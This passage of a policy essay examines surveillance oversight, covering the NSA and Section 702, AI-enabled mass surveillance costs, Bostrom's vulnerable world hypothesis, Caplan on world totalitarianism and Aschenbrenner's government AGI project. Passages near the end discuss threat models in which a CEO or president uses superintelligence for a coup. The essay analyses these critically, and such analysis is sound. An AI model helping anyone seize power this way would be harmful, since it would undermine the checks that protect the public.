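The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency whose five members can see classified material, reported on the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Officials had linked NSA surveillance to the disruption of more than fifty terrorist plots. As with Clipper, people from outside the agencies saw the secret evidence and found it weaker than officials had suggested.

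Three of the board's five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015, ruling that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the programme. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected with a particular number. The act also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government on new legal questions.

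Snowden's leak ended a surveillance programme within two years, after the court and the committees had allowed it for seven years. But he also exposed spying on foreign governments that was probably lawful, and he now lives in Russia, beyond the reach of American prosecutors. A government cannot fairly count leaks like his among its own safeguards, because they depend on an employee committing a crime.

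### Searching for Americans under Section 702

The court and the committees have done better with Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance act in 2008. It lets the agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Once a year the court reviews the kinds of intelligence the government wants and its rules for choosing targets and handling data. Companies must then hand over the targets' communications or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies can also collect messages that Americans send to these targets, and FBI agents can search the collection for information about an American without a warrant.

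This programme seems far more useful than the phone records were. The oversight board's staff, in *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), found that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on the programme. That does not prove the information mattered, but AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that the programme contributed to the 2022 strike that killed al-Qaida's leader, Ayman al-Zawahri.

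The FBI misused its access for years. A court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, revealed more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Fox News. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, says agents searched without a proper basis for the messages of people including protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), the Center for Democracy and Technology estimated that the FBI made more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022, or over 20 a day.

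| Year to 30 November | FBI searches for Americans | Share or number found improper |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3,394,053 | more than 278,000 in the court's opinion, though accounts differ on the period |
| 2022 | 119,383 | more than 8,000, by CDT's estimate |
| 2023 | 57,094 | no comparable figure |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 1.34% from April 2024 to April 2025 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | about 1.1% in the latest official figure |

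If all 278,000 improper searches took place in the year to November 2021, about one search in twelve that year was improper. At recent rates, the FBI would make no more than about a hundred improper searches a year.

Searches did fall, but by less than the table suggests. The 2021 total reported in Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) includes duplicates. Since 2022 the government has counted each search term once a year, however often agents use it. CyberScoop also notes that 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came in the first half of that year. Most of these were part of an investigation into foreign hackers targeting American infrastructure.

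Much of the improvement came from a change in software. Until the summer of 2021, an agent who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 collection unless they excluded it. The FBI then excluded it by default, and searches of it fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. Even without the 1.9 million, searches fell by more than 80%. The change followed years of audits by the Justice Department and complaints from the court, so the internal checks deserve some of the credit.

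When Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, it made the new default compulsory. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit every one afterwards. But the board's staff found that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline might be discouraging agents from making searches they ought to make. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, although such searches can be lawful and need extra approval.

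A more serious weakness of the official compliance rate is that it covers only searches that the FBI itself identified. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts that rate at 98.9%. According to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the court objected in March 2026 to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical account, adds that the FBI, CIA and NSA all used such filters, and that these searches could be missing from both the audits and the annual totals. Nobody has published the number of these searches.

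As in 2009, the court allowed the surveillance to continue despite the violations, this time for another year. Its ruling is still secret. Two senators complained in October that the government had missed its own 13 September deadline for releasing it. Eddington (2026), in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*, reported a similar dispute over the Justice Department's records of past violations.

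### When the law ran out

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that the agencies would have to justify it again. The 2024 extension was due to run out in April 2026. Republican leaders tried to pass renewals of five years and of 18 months, but Republican members who wanted more privacy protections helped defeat both. Congress then extended the law to 30 April, and then for another 45 days.

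Before the 45 days were up, President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had no known experience in national security. AP reports that he had alarmed people by using that job to promote dubious mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies. Democrats refused to extend the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. The House rejected another temporary extension by 218 votes to 198. The law lapsed on 12 June, the first time Congress had missed the deadline since 2008, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves on national security*.

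Locke had warned that when people grant powers to a ruler they trust, later rulers inherit those powers. Many Democrats voted for much the same reason. Trump later named a different candidate, but Congress still did not renew the law.

The surveillance continued anyway because the law allows collection until the court's latest annual approval runs out on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Members of Congress were then arguing over whether to attach a renewal to a larger bill, which would avoid a separate vote on requiring warrants. The delay protects the country from losing intelligence because of a political quarrel, but it also means Congress must refuse to renew the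 law for nine months before its refusal affects the agencies.

### A board with one member

The oversight board that investigated the phone records now has one member. Trump dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025. This left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board needs three members to open investigations or issue its own reports (Cato Institute, 2026). Two of the dismissed members sued. A district court ruled the dismissals unlawful, but the government appealed.

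The Supreme Court made the former oversight board members' case harder to win on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. *High court issues split decisions on Trump's control of executive board members* (Murray, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that the commission exercises executive power because it makes binding rules and brings lawsuits, so the president must control it. The oversight board can do neither, which gives its former members some basis for arguing that the ruling doesn't apply to them. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told an appeals court in November that Congress had meant the board to be independent. The case was still undecided in mid-November.

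The board's staff published their report on Section 702 on 2 April 2026, just before Congress was due to vote. They called the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and judged the 2024 reforms a success so far. Wyden told Nextgov that "no one should fall for it" (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules the full board adopted in October 2024.

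The staff may well have done honest work, and their totals match the government's published ones. But in 2014 readers could see that two members disputed the finding of illegality, and could weigh their reasons. Williams has no colleagues to disagree with her, and she knows that the president dismissed the others. Madison wanted each branch's officials to depend as little as possible on the people they were supposed to resist. The judges of the surveillance court meet that standard, but the board's members do not if the president can dismiss them at will.

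### The cost of watching everyone

In August 1975 Church warned that a dictator could turn the NSA's technology on Americans, and that "there would be no place to hide". But agencies could always collect far more than they could read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and a larger number of informers to watch a population of 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly two million full-time staff.

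AI removes much of this limit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), estimated what it would cost to have an AI model watch every security camera in America. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small units of text or image that AI companies charge for). The price was 10 cents per million tokens. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so:

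31,536,000 ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 frames per camera

3,153,600 × 1,000 = about 3.15 billion tokens per camera

3,153.6 million tokens × $0.10 per million = about $315 per camera

$315 × 100 million cameras = about $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in fiscal year 2024, so Congress would notice a new $30 billion programme.

Some of his assumptions make the total too low. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in the ten seconds between frames, so many cars would pass a camera unrecorded. Taking a frame every second would cost $315 billion. His price also covers only the model's input. If the model wrote 100 tokens of notes on each frame, at 40 cents per million tokens, that would add about $13 billion. Most of the cameras belong to shops and households, and many are not connected to any network the government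 could use, so getting the pictures might cost more than analysing them.

Most frames show an empty car park or corridor, so simple motion detection could also cut the cost by discarding them before the model processes them. If that removed 90% of the frames, the bill would fall to about $3 billion.

People would still have to check the model's alarms for mistakes, unless the government did not mind arresting the wrong people. The cameras would produce about 315 trillion frames a year. If the model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would raise about 864,000 a day, which 1,700 people could review if each handled 500. With one false alarm in every 10,000 frames, reviewing them would take more than 170,000 people, nearly twice the Stasi's full-time staff.

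Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, which would reduce the bill to about $315 million after two years and $3 million after four. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that prices for a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, so tenfold is at the low end. But those falls came partly from replacing large models with small ones, and a model that costs 10 cents per million tokens is already small. The cost of electricity and hardware will also limit how far prices can fall. If prices fell only threefold a year, the bill would still drop to about $390 million in four years, less than 0.4% of the intelligence budget.

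A government with narrower aims could afford this kind of surveillance now. At Patel's price, watching 100,000 cameras near government buildings, places of worship and common protest routes, at one frame per second, would cost about $315 million a year. Reading text would cost even less. If the 150,000 telegrams that NSA analysts read each month in the 1970s were 500 tokens long, a model could read a month's worth for $7.50.

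Patel writes that once this is technically possible, only the political expectation that Americans do not do such things will prevent it. This understates the legal limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across the city. But agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, more than two dozen advocacy groups told congressional leaders in November 2026 that agencies should not use purchased data to get around the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. Patel is more persuasive when he cites the phone records to argue that a promise to use AI only for "all lawful purposes"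 offers little protection because officials may interpret the law in secret.

Snowden could expose the phone-records programme because the NSA needed people like him to run its systems. An agency that uses AI to read what it collects will need fewer of them, so there will be fewer people who might object or go to the press. AI could also help the auditors by checking, at very little cost, every search an agency logs. But it could not check searches that nobody recorded, which was the problem with the filters.

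## Bostrom's case for preventive policing and world governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that civilisation may not survive without mass surveillance. He considers technologies so destructive and so easy to use that somebody would be bound to misuse them. If such a technology appears, he argues, governments will need the power to stop any of their citizens from using it, and some institution will need the power to make every government do so.

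### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn one yet, and that people cannot uninvent a technology.

In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's scenario, a government could have closed every physics department, but students would have guessed the secret and foreign scientists would have found it independently. It could have confiscated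 glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant police raids.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

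- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act for money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

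Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic combined.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to do this. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200 people. If each killed 150,000 people, slightly more than the usual estimate for Hiroshima, 15% of humanity would die. A germ that could kill billions after a single release would be worse, and would count as a Type-1 vulnerability even if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make.

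In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have a strong incentive to attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear submarines were easy to track and missiles were easy to destroy on the ground, so whichever superpower struck first would have survived. Each might then have attacked for fear that the other would. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. This would be the case if greenhouse gases were on course to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

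Type-0 covers accidents that nobody foresees. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. He considers this extremely unlikely, but points out that experts' calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons. It yielded 15, because one isotope of lithium contributed to the reaction when they had assumed it would not.

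Governments are the threat in the Type-2a case, and Bostrom accepts that giving them more power over their own citizens might increase that threat. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

### Why only two remedies are left

Bostrom considers four ways to survive a black ball. The world could restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals extremely well, or govern states effectively.

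Bostrom rejects a halt to all invention, since permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous work and speeding up protective work. For example, scientists could avoid research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium and put more effort into detecting disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it does not help for long if a weapon is permanently easier to build than the defence against it.

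Changing people's motives does little against Type-1 threats. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of people with destructive motives reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The chance of devastation then falls by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 percentage points, if the plausible range covers six orders of magnitude, and by 10 points if it covers three. Bostrom likewise suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

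That leaves policing and governance, and the policing would have to be far better than any country's today. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026*, authorities foiled 68% of terrorist plots by adults between 2022 and 2025. If they did equally well against 8,200 people with easy nuclear bombs, more than 2,600 would succeed. Foiling 99.9% would still let about eight through. Civilisation could survive eight attacks with the bomb, but perhaps not with the germ. The institute also found that lone attackers were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more.

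Even perfect policing in most countries would fail if one country refused to take part, because a plotter could work there. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates. Some institution would have to be able to overrule any state that refused.

This reasoning is sound if such a technology exists, because only near-perfect prevention can work when one malicious person is enough to cause a disaster and there is no defence. People dispute whether such a technology will ever exist, and whether it will arrive before a defence does.

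### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Bostrom says he chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors monitor the officers.

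Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person each year could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. This figure is a threshold rather than a forecast, although he expected falling prices to make the system affordable soon. Dwarkesh Patel's figures for AI surveillance give a rough idea of how close costs are to that threshold. At his rate of $315 a year for one camera that records a frame every ten seconds, a tag with four cameras that each recorded a frame every second would cost $12,600 a year, or 90 times Bostrom's threshold. The cost would reach $140 in about two years if prices fell tenfold each year, and in about four if they fell threefold. Hardware and staff would cost extra.

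Bostrom expects the public to demand such measures if a few great cities have already been destroyed. He thinks many people would then support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners.

### How far Bostrom endorses it

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He stops short of recommending the tag or a world government. He concludes that the hypothesis provides a reason to build up these powers, which people should weigh against the reasons not to. He says little about the reasons against because he thinks readers already know them.

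Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder forms of oversight. He would vet the staff of some biology laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own synthesis machines.

Bostrom also suggests that governments could build a system like the tag in advance and leave most of it switched off. Building it would take years, whereas police might have only days or hours to respond if a scientific paper revealed an easy way to kill millions. He concedes that a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever came to power next, but thinks the risk might be worth taking. To reduce that risk, he proposes that several independent parties should have to give permission before the system can operate.

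The Clipper chip had a similar safeguard, but both key-holding agencies answered to the president. A world government would make this problem harder, because every official and judge on Earth might depend on it for a job. Bostrom also writes that a single dominant superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be good enough for the purposes of his hypothesis. His argument therefore establishes how much power is needed, but gives no reason to trust whoever holds it.

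### A tyranny with no outside

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that a world government could be the greater danger. He writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that the main ones did not last long. He asks whether they were bound to fall or the world was lucky.

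Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that these totalitarian systems did not last. Nazi Germany had no serious opposition at home and fell because foreign armies conquered it. Stalin and Mao ruled securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems softened only when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan attributes this change largely to party officials seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out such comparisons, as North Korea has tried to do, but it then learns less from other countries and falls behind them militarily.

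A totalitarian world state would avoid this dilemma. It would have no foreign enemies to conquer it and no freer neighbours to make its officials doubt the system. It could also stagnate for centuries without falling behind rival states.

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
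|---|---|
| None, given everything he knew | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these numbers are guesses, and gives them partly because explicit numbers are easier to argue with. They do not fit very well with his claim that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, an overall risk of 5% means that the chance of a single world state is at most 20%. Unless he means a loose union whose members still count as countries, either his 5% is too low or his 25% is too high.

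He doubts that better surveillance of the public would make a regime last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technologies that would let the ruling party find and remove secret doubters in its ranks, such as brain scans, or that would keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He probably underestimates the danger of something like the freedom tag. If officials had to wear it too, the doubters among them could hardly talk to one another, and a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev might never find allies.

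Caplan also gives a reason to doubt that such a government would be good at preventing catastrophes. People who live in fear do not report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. This weakens the case for a world state, which would need to hear about new dangers early. But Caplan grants that totalitarian governments can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

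Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, treats a permanent bad regime as comparable to extinction because humanity would lose almost all of its potential even though it survived. In *The Precipice* (2020), he calls this an unrecoverable dystopia. A small group could force it on everyone else. It could also arise without a tyrant, if competition trapped people in a world none of them wanted, or if most people sincerely embraced a mistaken ideal and stopped anyone from questioning it. Even a popular and well-meaning world government might therefore do permanent harm if it could silence people who would have corrected its mistakes.

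Caplan and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he thinks people who predict doom are usually wrong, and that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Bostrom replied in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan expected any world government to begin as a democracy but thought it might not remain one, much as Locke warned about the successors of good kings.

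On Caplan's numbers, moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. If that tyranny is as bad as the devastation Bostrom describes, a world state would have to cut the risk of devastation by at least 25 points to be worthwhile. The threshold should arguably be higher, because a civilisation that lost 15% of its people could rebuild, whereas a lasting tyranny would allow no recovery while it ruled. Bostrom gives no probability for his hypothesis, so we can't tell whether he thinks a world state would meet the threshold.

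### What the body counts can show

Critics of government power often point out that governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The best-known figures come from Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist who used the word "democide" for murder by government. He first put the twentieth-century total at 174 million. On the University of Hawaii's *20th Century Democide* page, he raised it to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths from the famine under Mao and 50 million under colonial rule. He had previously counted none of the famine deaths as murder. Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) quotes him as saying that two books, including Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao, changed his mind about China.

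Terrorists have killed far fewer people. Knoema, a data company, used the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database to count more than 310,000 deaths between 1970 and 2014. The database covers attacks by non-state groups, not by governments, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023). Counts differ considerably. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths in 2025, and its highest total for any year since 2007 is 10,882. But the Maryland database has about 20,300 for 2019, according to Maryland Today.

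Rummel's total averages 2.62 million deaths a year, against about 6,900 a year from terrorism, which makes governments roughly 380 times as deadly. The two figures cover different periods, and his are probably too high. Barbara Harff, a scholar of genocide who admired his work, wrote that he almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. His definition is also broad, covering deaths from deliberate famine and forced labour, and even killings by rebels who control territory, whom many people would not call a government.

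Tomislav Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia against demographic research and found them much too high. Many came from hearsay and biased authors. Rummel had assumed that estimates that were too high and too low would roughly cancel out, but this fails when the high ones are extreme. For example, if careful historians estimate 100,000 deaths and a propagandist claims two million, the midpoint is more than a million. Rummel objected, and Dulić complained in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that Rummel had avoided the central point about unreliable sources.

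These disputes matter for the history of particular countries, but they do not change the conclusion that governments killed more people than terrorists did. Even if the true total were a quarter of Rummel's, governments would still have killed about 95 times as many people a year as terrorists.

The killing was also concentrated in a few regimes. In an earlier count on the University of Hawaii site, Rummel attributed 151 million deaths to just 15 regimes, and 84% of those deaths to Nazi Germany and a handful of communist regimes. He concluded that "power kills". Harff considers this too simple, because some very authoritarian states, such as Saudi Arabia, have killed comparatively few people, while democratic Sri Lanka killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and supporters in 1989 and 1990. She thinks power makes mass murder possible, but other factors, such as an ideology that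 excludes part of the population, help cause it. Her evidence still supports limits on power, because nobody can know in advance which government will adopt such an ideology.

However, the death tolls cannot settle the argument with Bostrom, because they come from a period when governments had armies, camps and nuclear weapons, while private groups mostly had guns and home-made bombs. Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill on a much larger scale and failed because it lacked a weapon that worked. If a technology gave such a group a reliable weapon, the group could kill more people in a week than terrorists have killed since 1970. Terrorism deaths are also low partly because governments spend heavily on preventing them.

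The historical figures may understate the danger from governments as well. Stalin and Mao needed millions of people to carry out their orders, and neither could monitor everyone. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an AI police force and robot workers could remove the risk of revolt and economic collapse that now deters rulers from mass murder. He adds that such a ruler would have less reason to kill, because the police could keep order without killing and automation would make the country rich. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes the ruler wants only power and wealth, whereas the regimes with the highest death tolls in Rummel's list were trying to remake society.

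### Restraint without a ruler

The political theorist Daniel Deudney offers an alternative to both the present system and a world state. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people are unsafe under anarchy, where nobody restrains the strong, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. He calls a third arrangement "negarchy", in which several powers restrain one another and none rules. His main historical example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias, and the central government had only a small army.

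Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy between states too dangerous because they let states destroy one another so quickly. He proposes that governments bind themselves through arms control, with mutual inspection and fewer weapons ready to fire. This extends Madison's approach to the whole world, and it preserves the independent countries that Caplan considers the best protection against a lasting tyranny. But the parties must agree, and the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do so over the Baruch Plan. The American example also ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

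Mutual restraint suits the Type-2a and Type-2b cases reasonably well, because states either pose the danger or can control it. Bostrom would say mutual restraint is too unreliable, and he can point to decades in which the nuclear powers failed to disarm. But his definition of global governance allows for strong multilateral institutions, so he and Deudney disagree here mainly about how much power those institutions need.

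The hardest case is a germ that a few people could make and that could kill billions after one release. Treaties between governments do not restrain those people, so each government would have to find them by watching its own citizens very closely, and every other government would need proof that it was doing so. Deudney's approach could help with the proof. Inspectors from rival countries, who would not be paid by the government they were inspecting, could check each surveillance system for gaps and abuse. But his approach cannot replace the surveillance, and a country that refused to take part would still endanger everyone.

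It would also give up some of the protection that Caplan values. If every country had to adopt something like the freedom tag, none could show the others what life was like without it, even if all remained independent. Their elections, courts and economies could still differ, so the loss would be smaller than under a single world state.

A better defence against the weapon would avoid much of this trouble. In the same book as Caplan's chapter, the nanotechnology writers Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder argue that many powers, even some unreliable ones, could safely coexist if defence were easier than attack. For germs, that would mean detecting outbreaks early, filtering the air in buildings and making vaccines quickly. If these measures kept a release from killing more than a few thousand people, policing that was 99.9% effective might be good enough, and no government would need to watch everyone.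 Bostrom also supports this kind of work, but warns that some weapons may never have an adequate defence.

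## A government-run AI project and public ownership of AI companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the "who else" argument to AI in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, within a few years. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after. He thought it insane that the American government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He admitted that there were "no good options here" but considered a government project the only sane choice.

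### Aschenbrenner's case

Much of his case concerns the chain of command. He argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. Laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He writes that AI companies' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", probably referring to OpenAI, where a nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days. He adds that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving companies nuclear weapons.

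Aschenbrenner also thinks security alone might be reason enough for a government project. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. He expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing them its top priority, and doubts that a private company could prevent it. A government could vet and monitor researchers, move them to secure buildings and guard the data centres.

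Aschenbrenner also argues that competing companies have an incentive to neglect safety, whereas a single project could use part of its lead over China to slow down and solve problems. He accepts that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly. But he expects the situation to change every week once AI systems do most AI research, and thinks the decisions will resemble wartime ones. He also wants the government to keep superintelligence away from terrorists and hostile states.

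In a footnote, Aschenbrenner explains that a company's chief executive could carry out a coup without employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president who controlled the system wouldn't need people's help either, so one of Aschenbrenner's safeguards, that generals would refuse illegal orders, would be much weaker. He says the country needs a government project "regardless of the Administration", but the courts and norms he relies on are stronger under some administrations than others.

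His security argument is better, because intelligence agencies know more than companies about foreign spies. But Klaus Fuchs passed secrets out of the Manhattan Project, and the NSA lost its EternalBlue hacking tool, so government custody would not end the risk of theft. The agencies could also vet a company's staff and help guard its buildings without taking over its research.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to act quickly or skilfully. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner tells this story to show that the government eventually mobilises, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The story also counts against the epistemic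 case, since for two years a few scientists understood the danger much better than officials did.

Aschenbrenner suggests running the Project as a joint venture between AI companies, cloud computing providers and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. The government would not need to nationalise the companies outright by taking ownership of them. Companies could later develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner. He concedes that this would give private companies an unusually large role for such a dangerous weapon, since contractors who make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one. He leaves for later the details of whose staff could copy the model weights and whose orders they would follow, though these matter a great deal in such a venture.

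### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that a government project is inevitable, though it may not be a good one. He expected some form of project by 2027 or 2028. He also expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, democratic allies to join, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

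By early December 2026 none of this had happened, although his deadline was one to two years away. He was right that the government would become much more involved. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and restricted access to Anthropic's top models. He also predicted that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that could hack critical systems, would prompt calls for a government takeover. Calls for nationalisation grew after Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public immediately.

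A forecast of "some form" of project is hard to prove wrong, because someone could argue that existing contracts and security rules already count as one. There is little sign of a project that requires the companies to merge. So far the government has mostly used oversight, and it has delayed or restricted the models without taking custody of them.

Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early, so that officials have a couple of years to improve security and learn the subject. This is reasonable if he is right that the project is inevitable. But officials who believe his prediction could make it come true by starting a project that would not otherwise have existed.

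### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel agrees with Aschenbrenner that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but he does not think this is a reason to entrust it to the government. He thinks nobody is qualified to manage its development, including the White House and the Pentagon.

This identifies a real gap in the argument, but Aschenbrenner could accept this and still think the government is the least bad choice. Patel therefore needs an alternative. He proposes leaving AI development to many competing companies and outlawing particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks. He also wants laws that limit the government's own uses of AI, especially for surveillance and censorship.

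He compares AI to industrialisation, arguing that it has thousands of uses across the economy, like factories and engines, while a nuclear bomb does one thing. The industrial revolution eventually produced bombers, chemical weapons and nuclear bombs. Free societies restricted those weapons but did not give the state control of every factory, and he thinks they should treat AI the same way.

Industrialisation is a better comparison than the atomic bomb for most uses of AI, but it has two weaknesses. Industrialisation took generations, which gave legislatures time to see what the new machines did, while Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of technical progress into a few years. Banning a destructive use also works badly if one violation could kill millions. To stop someone making a pathogen like the ones Bostrom worries about, somebody would have to control access to the AI that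 can design it, or to the materials needed to make it, before anyone broke the law.

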